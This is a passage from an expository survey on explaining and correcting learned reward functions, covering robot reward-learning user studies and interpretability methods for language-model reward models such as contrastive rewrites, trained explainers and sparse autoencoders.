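If people mostly want explanations for things they didn't expect, a robot could save them time by explaining only those. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a robot cleaning a kitchen. Each participant read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected. In one, the robot is supposed to load cups from a table into the dishwasher but goes to the dishwasher first, even though the table is closer. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

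Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). According to the fitted curve, about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation, compared with 71% of those one point higher on the scale.

Participants also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were.

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
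|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher scenario, a key fact is that the robot can't open the door while holding cups. Participants preferred to hear this without much other information, which supports short explanations that focus on what the listener doesn't know. But they were giving opinions about imaginary situations and didn't have to use the explanations for anything.

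Surprise also isn't a reliable sign of a fault. The kitchen robot's detour was surprising but justified, while the cup robot's owner won't be surprised by anything it does while they are out of the room. Wang and colleagues propose that a robot keep a list of the actions a user expects after each action, explain any action that isn't on the list, and then add it, so that the user doesn't have to hear the same explanation twice. But if the action is a fault, the robot will explain it once and then treat it as expected, whether or not the user is happy with it.

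### Testing a reward against a known intention

People who know what reward they intend can test a robot for faults without waiting for it to do something unexpected. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test. They call a robot aligned with a person in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward, and approximately aligned if the policy falls short by no more than a chosen amount. They aim to check this with as few questions as possible.

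We can ask the robot which of two paths it prefers or, if its reward is linear, work out the answer by scoring both paths with its weights. The robot passes if the path the person prefers scores higher. The cup robot fails on paths A and B because its reward scores A higher. A tie must also count as a failure, because a reward that is zero everywhere would tie on every question, and a robot with that reward might do anything.

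For a whole environment, Brown and colleagues write down such a comparison for every pair of a best action and a worse one, then remove those that follow from the rest, which may leave very few. In a small island world, the intended reward gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for an ordinary square and 50 for water. Two questions are enough here: one checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to continuing across ordinary squares, and the other that it prefers ordinary squares to water.

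Testing a reward takes fewer questions than learning one because the test only has to separate good rewards from bad ones. In a driving simulator, the researchers collected 100 answers from a simulated person and reduced them to a test. One such test had six questions and judged every reward in the evaluation correctly. A pilot study with answers from real people produced a test that was 72% accurate. The person still has to give the original answers, but can then use the same short test on any number of robots.

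A robot can pass the test without having learned the right weights. A cup robot with a penalty of 1.2 points per second above a laptop would pass the question about A and B by 0.2 points. If moving a desk made path B a metre longer, the robot would carry the coffee over the laptop again. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and intended reward, but the tester has to build special environments for them and see the robot's whole policy in each.

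Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. They suggest that robots could detect missing features and ask about them, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does. The tester can miss a feature too. An owner who forgets about laptops will write a test that the robot passes.

### If the intention is known, why learn a reward?

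If the owner could write down the intended reward, −d − 4c − 2p − 10s, they could give it to the robot without any lessons. So explanation by difference may seem to work only for people who never needed to teach a robot.

But Brown and colleagues distinguish people who know their reward well enough to write it down from people who can only say which behaviour they prefer. The cup robot's owner has never written down a weight for laptops, and might not think of laptops if asked for a list of rules, but would object on seeing coffee pass over one. To use an explanation by difference, the owner only has to recognise that "time above the laptop carries no penalty" is wrong.

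Research on packing objects into boxes supports this distinction. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, point out that people often leave things out or make mistakes when they specify a task directly. Their algorithm finds rules that hold in all of several boxes a person has packed, such as "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". It keeps a rule only if randomly placed objects would be unlikely to satisfy it. In a study with people, learning the rules from examples had advantages over asking people to state them.

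But people can recognise only what they see or hear about, so someone still has to put a laptop in the room, or at least mention one.

### When the owner is wrong about the world

Even a carefully stated intention can be a poor standard for judging a learned reward. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study people who know what outcome they want but are mistaken about how the world works. A person accepts a reward if they believe it will lead the robot to that outcome. The reward is misspecified if a robot that follows it perfectly in the real world could fail to produce the outcome. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases, every reward the person would accept is misspecified.

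Their proof uses a robot that can press one of two switches. The left switch leads to a safe state and the right one to an unsafe state, but the person believes the opposite. If the reward favours the right switch, the person accepts it and the robot reaches the unsafe state. If it favours the left switch, the robot reaches the safe state, but the person rejects the reward because they believe it leads to danger.

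This example depends on the reward being attached to the switches. If the person could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, they would accept that reward expecting the robot to press the right switch. The robot would press the left one, and the person would still get the safe state they wanted. A mistaken belief therefore does the most damage when people reward a means instead of an end. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often do this by building their own solution to a task into the reward. For example, an owner who believes that all the laptops are on the right side of the office might reward the cup robot for keeping left.

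Comparing the learned reward with the intended one would not reveal this kind of fault. If the robot learned to keep left exactly as the owner intended, the difference would be zero, but the robot would still fly over any laptops on the left. The owner needs to know where the laptops are rather than the weights. Model reconciliation can include such facts, as in the Fetch example.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution is to infer which outcomes the person might have intended. Given the person's beliefs, their algorithm lists the states that every best policy would visit, which might be goals, and those that none would visit, which might be forbidden. If the robot can't visit every possible goal while avoiding every state that might be forbidden, it asks about particular states, such as "do I need to avoid this square?"

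In simulated grids with up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed about one to 14 questions on average. A simplified version of an earlier method, which converts the same two lists into a single reward and asks no questions, usually violated at least one of the person's expectations. The algorithm would be harder to use with real people, because the simulated person always answered correctly and the algorithm already knew all of that person's mistaken beliefs.

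A stated intention can also be incomplete. If the owner forgets to mention spills, the difference between the learned reward and the statement will include −10s, as if the robot had invented a penalty. The owner will probably realise that the robot is right. A system should therefore present a difference as something to check, because it doesn't show which one is wrong, the learned reward or the statement.

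### Reading an intention into an explanation

Owners who know what they want from a robot can easily believe that its learned reward matches. The explanation "It avoids spills" is true of the cup robot, but an owner who reasons that spills matter most near a laptop may conclude that the robot keeps away from laptops. "It handles coffee carefully" is a worse explanation because the owner can take it to mean almost anything.

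People make this kind of mistake even with precise descriptions. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal logic, whether rules for a robot team playing capture the flag guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to follow. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss, which suggests a bias towards approving whatever they were shown. Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference.

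Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal logic did better but tended to be overconfident. The rules in the study were logical formulas, not lists of weights, so the exact figures may not apply to reward functions. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on an owner who reads an explanation and says the robot sounds fine.

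A simple precaution is to check whether the explanation would also be true of the intended reward. If so, as with "it avoids spills", the explanation can't reveal a fault. "Time above the laptop doesn't lower the reward" is false of the intended reward, so it gives the owner something to object to. The prediction tests described earlier also help, because an owner who expects the robot to take path B has read their own intention into the explanation.

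## Do explanations help people correct a wrong reward?

Telling an owner that the cup robot's reward has no penalty for time above a laptop doesn't correct the reward. The owner still has to teach the robot again, and the robot has to learn correctly from the new lesson. The owner can then ask for another explanation, compare it with what they want, and teach again until they have no more objections.

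A robot can also use explanations to correct a person. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that plays a colour version of Sudoku with a human partner. The robot assumes that someone who plays badly is playing sensibly for the wrong reward. It estimates which rules the person knows from their moves, simulates how they would play if they learned one more, and explains the rule that would help most.

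Twenty-six people played the game. The robot warned players when they were about to make the puzzle unsolvable, and for some it also explained which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning still made the puzzle unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. A difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Several people who ignored the warning without a reason said they hadn't trusted it because no reason was given. People who heard reasons rated the robot as more helpful than those who heard only warnings, but not as significantly more intelligent or sociable.

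This robot had the correct reward from the start. When a person corrects a robot, the person knows the intended reward but can't see what the robot has learned, and the robot can't identify what is wrong with its learned reward.

### Rejecting one explanation and choosing another

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents a method that lets a person correct a reward by judging explanations of it. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car learns when to stop from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. No recording shows a dog on its own. At least four reward functions fit these recordings, but they differ in what else they would make the car stop for.

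| Candidate | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| R2 | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| R3 (intended) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| R4 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The system first uses people's rankings of recorded drives to estimate each candidate's probability, and adopts the most probable one. Suppose this is R2. A tester picks a situation from the recordings, such as a dog with its owner, and asks the system to explain the reward there. The system gives the reward and a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature that shows how that feature affects the reward. R2 gives dogs a low number, so the tester rejects the explanation.

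The system then explains the same situation using another candidate reward, and the tester chooses whichever explanation is closer to the right reasoning. For linear rewards, the system rules out every candidate whose explanation would be more like the rejected one than the chosen one. It adopts the most probable remaining candidate and repeats the process until the tester approves all its explanations. If the reward is a neural network, the system instead trains the network so that its explanations are more like the ones the tester chose.

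The explanation of a familiar situation already shows the fault, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog alone in the road, and nobody has to record a car meeting one, which could be dangerous.

The cup robot's owner could use the same method. Suppose the robot shows two lists of weights that differ only in the weight on time above a laptop, which is 0 in one and −5 in the other. The owner picks −5. This rules out every candidate whose weight is closer to 0 than to −5, so the penalty must be more than 2.5 points per second. If the owner next prefers −5 to −10, the penalty must also be less than 7.5, which leaves a range that includes the intended penalty of 4.

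Mahmud and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, each choice between two random explanations halves the set of candidate rewards on average. Seven choices would therefore remove about 99% of them, although real explanations may not be random in the way the proof requires. A tester who could supply the correct weights would need only one step, but could also have specified the reward directly.

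### Results in five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five tasks where the training data left out something important. In one, lava never appeared during training. In another, the colours of coins and enemies never changed, so the system could learn to pursue a colour. The table shows the average true reward that agents earned in new situations. The last column is for agents that had the true reward.

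| Task | Rankings only | With gradients | With saliency maps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe driving route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The saliency maps here, unlike gradients, don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. A tester can therefore confirm that dogs matter without indicating whether the car should stop for them. In the dog task, agents trained with this feedback did much worse than agents trained without explanations.

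Collecting more trajectories could not replace explanations. For linear rewards, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories, while 64 choices between explanations were enough for the method to reach its best accuracy. For neural networks, the corresponding numbers were 1,024 trajectories and 256 choices.

Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with people. They obtained these results by assuming a tester who always chooses correctly and judges similarity between explanations the same way the system does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) lists the need for such explanations among the more restrictive assumptions in this area of research.

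People may well choose wrongly. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants tried to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function was aligned, they succeeded 93% of the time. They compared whole reward functions rather than explanations of single situations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tester will make 64 correct choices in a row.

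### A robot that says what it is unsure about

In Mahmud's method, the tester has to spot the fault. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot carrying a mug of coffee does more of this work by trying to identify the features its teacher neglected. It looks mainly for features that vary widely between demonstrations, as neglected features tend to do.

But some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs an estimate of how much variation to expect. The researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features, and measured how much each feature varied when the demonstrators attended to it and when they didn't. If the observed variation in the robot's distance from the laptop is 15 times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it, that is strong evidence that the real demonstrator ignored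 it too. The robot uses such evidence from all the features to compare every possible set of neglected features, and picks the most probable one. There are 16 possible sets with four features and 256 with eight, so removing irrelevant features first leaves far fewer sets to compare.

The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle, for example, distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on this. It gives the named feature the most weight when learning from the new demonstrations, and the other features the most weight when learning from the original ones. Without this weighting, a teacher who concentrated on the laptop and let the mug tilt could accidentally teach the robot that tilting doesn't matter.

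In simulations, this method generally recovered the intended reward faster than asking about features at random. The exception was height above the table, which needed the least correction. Even when the simulated teacher ignored height, the robot did well from the start, because demonstrations that were good in other ways could happen to keep the mug low.

### Twelve people and a real robot arm

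The researchers then compared three ways for the robot to ask for help. In the first, it only asked for a demonstration. In the second, called a rollout, it first carried the mug along the path that its current reward favoured. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about.

Twelve people tried all three conditions, guiding a real robot arm by hand. Before each condition, the researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave three demonstrations for a robot that needed help with distance to people and three for one that needed it with distance to the laptop. Rewards are scaled so that the gap between the best and worst test paths is 1.

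| Request | Change in reward | Workload (NASA-TLX) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to a better reward on average, and it was significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001), but the advantage was only about 0.04 on this scale. Workload, preference and the time people took did not differ significantly.

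Much of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the reward relearned from the explanation group's demonstrations got worse by 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183).

The researchers argue that a robot shouldn't use this weighting without an explanation, because it can't know what the teacher was attending to. This is reasonable, but a study of 12 people is too small to rule out the possibility that a robot could use the weighting without explaining itself and do almost as well.

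The explanations did affect people's behaviour. Most people who received one said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas people who watched a rollout often misjudged which feature the robot needed help with. After an explanation, people were also less consistent about the other features. For example, when the robot asked about distance to people, the distance to the laptop varied over three times as much as without guidance.

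But the average value of the named feature barely changed. For the laptop, where a higher value means farther away, it was 0.380 after an explanation and 0.378 without guidance. People had understood the request in two ways. Some kept as far from the laptop as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

The robot had named a feature without saying what might be wrong with the feature's weight. An explanation by difference, such as "I have no penalty for being near the laptop", would have been clearer, but it requires knowing the intended weight. The robot could at least have stated the current weight. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

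### When watching the robot does help

People may still be able to learn from watching a robot, despite the rollout's failure. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot to reach goals in a grid. After every five demonstrations, everyone saw a score showing the share of squares from which the robot could reach a goal. One group also watched five of the robot's paths, including successes and failures.

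Everyone who saw the paths eventually taught the robot to reach a goal from every square, while four people in the other group still hadn't managed it after ten rounds. People who saw the paths also needed fewer demonstrations and were better at predicting the robot's actions, with an average of 4.0 out of 5 correct at the end, compared with 3.3 in the other group. They were not more certain of their predictions overall and did not rate their understanding or their teaching more highly.

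Two differences may account for the better result. It is easier to see that a robot never reached its goal than that it passed slightly too close to a laptop. Also, each square in the grid was its own feature, so a failed path showed people roughly where to teach next. A path across a table changes several features at once, so the viewer has to guess which one is wrong.

The choice of which paths to show people also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard in which people taught better after seeing how well a robot's learning carried over to new starting points. Seeing the robot start from points they had already taught or picked themselves made no significant difference.

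### Choosing between two paths

If a teacher neglected a feature because it was hard to demonstrate, asking for another demonstration may not solve the problem. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, therefore uses a different kind of request, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks the better one.

The robot sorts its features into three groups. For well-taught features, it keeps what it has learned about the weights. For neglected features, it discards what it has learned and treats all weights as equally likely. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it assumes that the weights are close to zero. It then looks for the pair of paths that should reveal the most about the weights when compared. Since it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, it tends to choose paths that differ in those features.

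Discarding the old weights matters because poor teaching can make a robot confident in the wrong ones. If the cup robot had learned from careless demonstrations that laptops don't matter, it might need several answers to undo that mistake. In simulations with one or two neglected features, the new method earned 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The advantage was largest after four questions, at 30.8%.

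The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it. It then assumes that only this feature influenced the answer. This makes the answer easier to interpret but leaves out how to weigh the feature against others. For example, an owner who thinks only about laptops would prefer path B to path A even if B were 100 metres longer. The robot can learn from this answer that laptops matter, but not how many metres of detour they are worth.

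The same problem appeared in the simulations. When the teacher had neglected one feature, explanations helped most during the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot asked more. The researchers suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature, but they haven't tested this.

### Better questions and explanations together

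In the user study, another 12 people answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, distance to the laptop and distance to a person. They did this under four conditions, with and without the improved choice of questions and with and without an explanation. The second column of the table gives the average gain in reward over the condition with neither, divided by the standard deviation of that gain across people.

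| Condition | Standardised gain | Workload (0 to 100) | Average preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Improved questions | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Improved questions and explanations each led to a better reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after excluding variation explained by the other effects, was 0.92 for the questions, 0.87 for the explanations and 0.58 for the extra benefit of combining them.

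These effects are very large, but effect sizes depend on how consistent the gains were as well as how big they were. Every participant started with a robot that had learned from the same simulated demonstrations, which removed a major source of variation, since real teachers would neglect different things to different degrees. The explanation condition also changed how the robot interpreted the answers, and unlike the earlier study, this one did not separate that change from the effect on people's attention.

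Explanations made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and reduced the workload. They did not significantly change whether people felt that the questions covered what mattered. People also did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations (p = 0.23). One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing all the features.

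People who chose between paths rated the task as much less physically demanding than did people who had guided the robot arm after hearing an explanation (an average of 3.8 compared with 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 compared with 24.2), but not significantly. The two studies used different people.

### When the robot asks about the wrong thing

In both user studies, the researchers made sure that the robot named the right feature. A robot working alone can name the wrong one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, if the robot wrongly concludes that a well-taught feature was neglected, it discards a good weight. In some of the simulations, this made the reward worse at first, until people's answers replaced what the robot had discarded.

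A robot may consider the right feature but measure it badly. The researchers tested some of the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After ten questions, the new method kept the knife away from both, whereas the standard method took it closer to whichever one the original lessons had neglected. But the robot measured its distance to the centre of the stove, so it could pass near the edge while the measured distance was still large, and more questions about that feature would not correct the measurement.

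Neither method can detect a neglected feature that isn't on the robot's list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to suggest missing features, then checks whether a reward that includes them can explain the demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a person's complaint instead. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

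The newer method, which can widen and remove features as well as add them, scored 0.99 out of 1 in a simulated task that required all three kinds of edit. The earlier method, which can only add features, scored 0.69. Twelve people who corrected simulated robots in their own words also rated the newer method as better at understanding what they meant. However, it relies on the language model's common sense and reportedly breaks down for personal or unusual preferences.

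Physical corrections can be ambiguous even when people know what they want. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table and lengthen its path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* suggests moving the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the laptop's position changes. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could identify which object mattered from movements of the arm, but one could when the researchers moved the laptop. The researchers made all these corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether other people would find this method natural.

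### What if the person has forgotten too?

The participants in the two studies of neglected features always knew the right answer, since the researchers had told them the robot's goals. The people who corrected robots in words had even more help, because they saw the robot's path beside the path they were supposed to want.

At home, an owner may have forgotten to include laptops in the robot's lessons. A question about laptops could remind them, even before they give another demonstration. But an owner who doesn't care about laptops might assume that the robot has a good reason to ask, and start avoiding them. As a precaution, *Robots That Know What to Ask* proposes that the robot ask whether a feature matters before it asks for demonstrations. Neither study could show how often such a question would remind or mislead people, since every participant had already heard that the robot should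 keep away from the laptop.

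## How are the reward models of language models explained?

A reward model scores written answers to prompts. Developers usually make one by replacing the last layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then use its scores to train another language model.

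The cup robot's paths came with a short list of measurements, but researchers haven't agreed on such a list for text. We could describe an answer by its length, tone, accuracy, layout or thousands of other properties. Because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, we also can't tell whether 4.8 is a high score without knowing the scores of other answers. The intended reward is something like "a good answer", which is harder to write down than anything the robot's owner wants.

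In other ways the task is easier. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) points out that a reward model outputs one number, while a language model outputs a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next words or word pieces. Text is also easy to edit, so anyone can change one sentence of an answer and score it again.

Some developers build a reward model from readable parts. ArmoRM, for example, scores an answer on 19 objectives and combines the results. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that such scores don't show why an answer did badly on, say, helpfulness. Researchers have tried two other approaches: describing behaviours in words and testing them by rewriting answers, and looking for features inside the model.

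### Rewriting answers along fixed attributes

Jiang and colleagues explained reward models using 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. Given two answers, a language model finds the words related to one attribute. It then rewrites the higher-scoring answer to be worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring answer to be better. The reward model scores the rewrite. If the ranking of the two answers flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual; otherwise, it is a semifactual.

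In one example, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and a small reward model preferred the answer that avoided the question. The model correctly gave a lower score when a rewrite encouraged more discussion of dog fights, but it gave a higher score when a rewrite was disrespectful to the user or included false information. Two larger reward models also favoured some of the disrespectful rewrites.

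The method can also distinguish reward models that prefer the same answer for different reasons. Two models with the same design but different training data both preferred an answer that declined to reveal details about a phone number. One switched after rewrites on five attributes, including relevance and assertiveness. The other switched only after the rewrites on sensitivity and informativeness, so Jiang and colleagues consider its preference more trustworthy.

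One method summarises a reward model by counting how often changing each attribute flips the model's preference. As a check, the method was used to compare three models on a dataset about harmful requests. The only model trained on this dataset was also the one whose preferences depended most on harm.

These counts depend on how close the original scores were. Suppose a less helpful rewrite lowers the preferred answer's score by two points. The preference flips if the other answer was one point behind, but not if it was three points behind, even though helpfulness matters equally in both cases. Flips can also be hard to find. The method could flip the preference both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the other in 80% of pairs from a dataset about helpfulness, but in only 33% of pairs from a dataset with much longer answers.

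### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

A language model asked to change one property of an answer often changes others too. *RATE*, also from 2024, warns that these extra changes can badly distort estimates of what a reward model rewards, and corrects for them by rewriting each answer twice.

Suppose a reward model gives a polite answer with spelling mistakes a score of 2.0. A language model removes the politeness but also corrects the spelling, and the score rises to 2.5, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes politeness. We then ask the language model to put the politeness back, and the score rises to 3.1. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so comparing them with each other, instead of with the original, shows that politeness adds 0.6 points.

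This removes side effects that both rewrites share. But if the language model makes an answer longer whenever it adds politeness, the estimate will still include the effect of length.

### Training a model to explain another

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a reward model responds to, and a word like "clarity" covers many things. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) instead trains a language model, the explainer, to write its own explanations. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, is told which answer scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

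Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then writes several explanations for each of 4,000 other pairs, and the researchers test every explanation in two ways:

- **Add:** a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise.
- **Remove:** a language model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

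Before each rewrite, the language model picks out short phrases that show where the behaviour is present or missing. Its edits centre on those phrases and are meant to leave everything else unchanged, including any mistakes. The explainer is then trained to favour explanations that passed both tests over those that didn't. Once trained, it can explain a new pair without any rewriting.

One prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer rambled about cattle and wings. When the language model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The higher-scoring answer already began by saying that cattle can't fly. Moving that statement to the end lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

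The table shows results for the reward model FsfairX on 300 new pairs of answers. The last column comes from a different test, in which a language model reads an explanation and both answers, then picks the answer that would score higher if only the explanation counted.

| Source of explanations | Passed add | Passed remove | Passed both | Picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes (Jiang and colleagues) | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
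| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Explainer after both stages | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

The improvement came from the second stage, since the explainer did no better than GPT-4o before that stage. The best explainer was also the smallest of the three trained. For two other reward models, the best versions of the explainer passed both tests 41% of the time for one and 45% for the other. When the researchers repeated the training three times with the smallest explainer on one of these models, it beat GPT-4o by an average of only about six percentage points.

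### Why do so many explanations still fail?

More than half of the best explainer's explanations failed at least one test. We calculate from the table that about 27% passed only one test and 25% passed neither.

Many of these failed explanations probably describe a real difference between the answers that doesn't affect the reward model's scores. 92% of the explanations pointed to the higher-scoring answer but only 48% passed both tests, so at least 43% pointed to the right answer and failed at least one test. This is the problem of correlated features again, because two answers to the same prompt differ in many ways at once.

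Some explanations that fail may still be correct, because one feature can substitute for another in earning the reward. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point to answers with numbered steps, headings or both. Adding steps to an answer with neither raises its score by a point. But if the higher-scoring answer has both, removing the steps changes nothing, so "it uses numbered steps" fails the remove test, because a sentence about one behaviour can't describe a reward that depends on combinations.

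The rewrites can also change more than they should. Language models gave them average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was intended, but in one published example a side effect may have helped an explanation pass. The explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that ask the user what type of wave they mean. To add this question to an answer, the language model replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and the reward model's score rose by 2.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from deleting the irrelevant question, since removing the question about wave type from the other answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

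Both changes counted as passes because any change in the right direction, however small, is enough. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, an explanation would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The fixed attributes did no better than this, and some of the explainer's 48% may be luck too. Still, requiring both tests offers some protection against side effects. A language model that improves every answer it rewrites would help explanations pass the add test but make them fail the remove test.

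The researchers also combined explanations of 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The list includes a preference for answers that keep to the question and another for answers that go beyond it and add background. Both may be true for different prompts, but the list has no weights, so a reader can't tell which preference will outweigh the other for a new answer.

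### What is a sparse autoencoder?

Rewriting uses only the reward model's inputs and outputs. The alternative is to look at the numbers the model computes in between. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. A typical list has 4,096 numbers, and each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so we learn little by reading one on its own.

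A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations. The autoencoder measures how strongly each pattern is present, keeps the K strongest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the patterns that remain:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b

Here z holds the strengths, the columns of W_dec are the patterns, and b is a starting point that is the same for every list. Training adjusts these numbers to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

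For example, suppose x has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and the network measures each pattern's strength by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in x and adding the results, the strengths are 3, 4 and 5. With K = 1, the network keeps only the third pattern, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly.

The first two patterns can build any list, so without a limit on the number of patterns, the network wouldn't need the third. The limit makes it worth learning combinations that often occur together. Researchers call these combinations features and hope that they match ideas people can name. To name a feature, they collect the passages in which it is strongest and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

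### A reward built from internal features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the dictionary into the reward model. The model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes their activations through a sparse autoencoder, and calculates a linear reward, like the cup robot's, from the strengths of the features. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. The researchers first trained the autoencoder on about a billion words and word pieces of general text. They then trained the weights, along with the layers below the autoencoder, on ordinary comparisons between answers.

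Making the reward more readable didn't reduce its accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The best open model it was compared with, which was about six times as large, scored 72.5. Replacing the trained dictionary with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

GPT-4o named the features. "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. A positive weight may matter very little to the model's choices. For example, if two answers to a maths question contain the same amount of calculation, the calculation feature adds the same amount to both scores and does not affect which is higher.

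The researchers also changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of good answers to safety-related prompts and left other scores almost unchanged. This shows that the feature is active mainly where they expected, but the test covers only one of thousands of features.

### Are the names right?

The example passages give some reason to doubt the feature names. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature is active on "Never ask for sensitive information via email or text message," which fits the name. But it is also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which is a polite way to end an answer. A developer might be pleased to see a positive weight on this feature, but part of that weight may reward stock phrases.

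Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models that they had already trained. They added up the strength of each feature over all the answers that the training data marked as better (h⁺) and over all the answers marked as worse (h⁻), then calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

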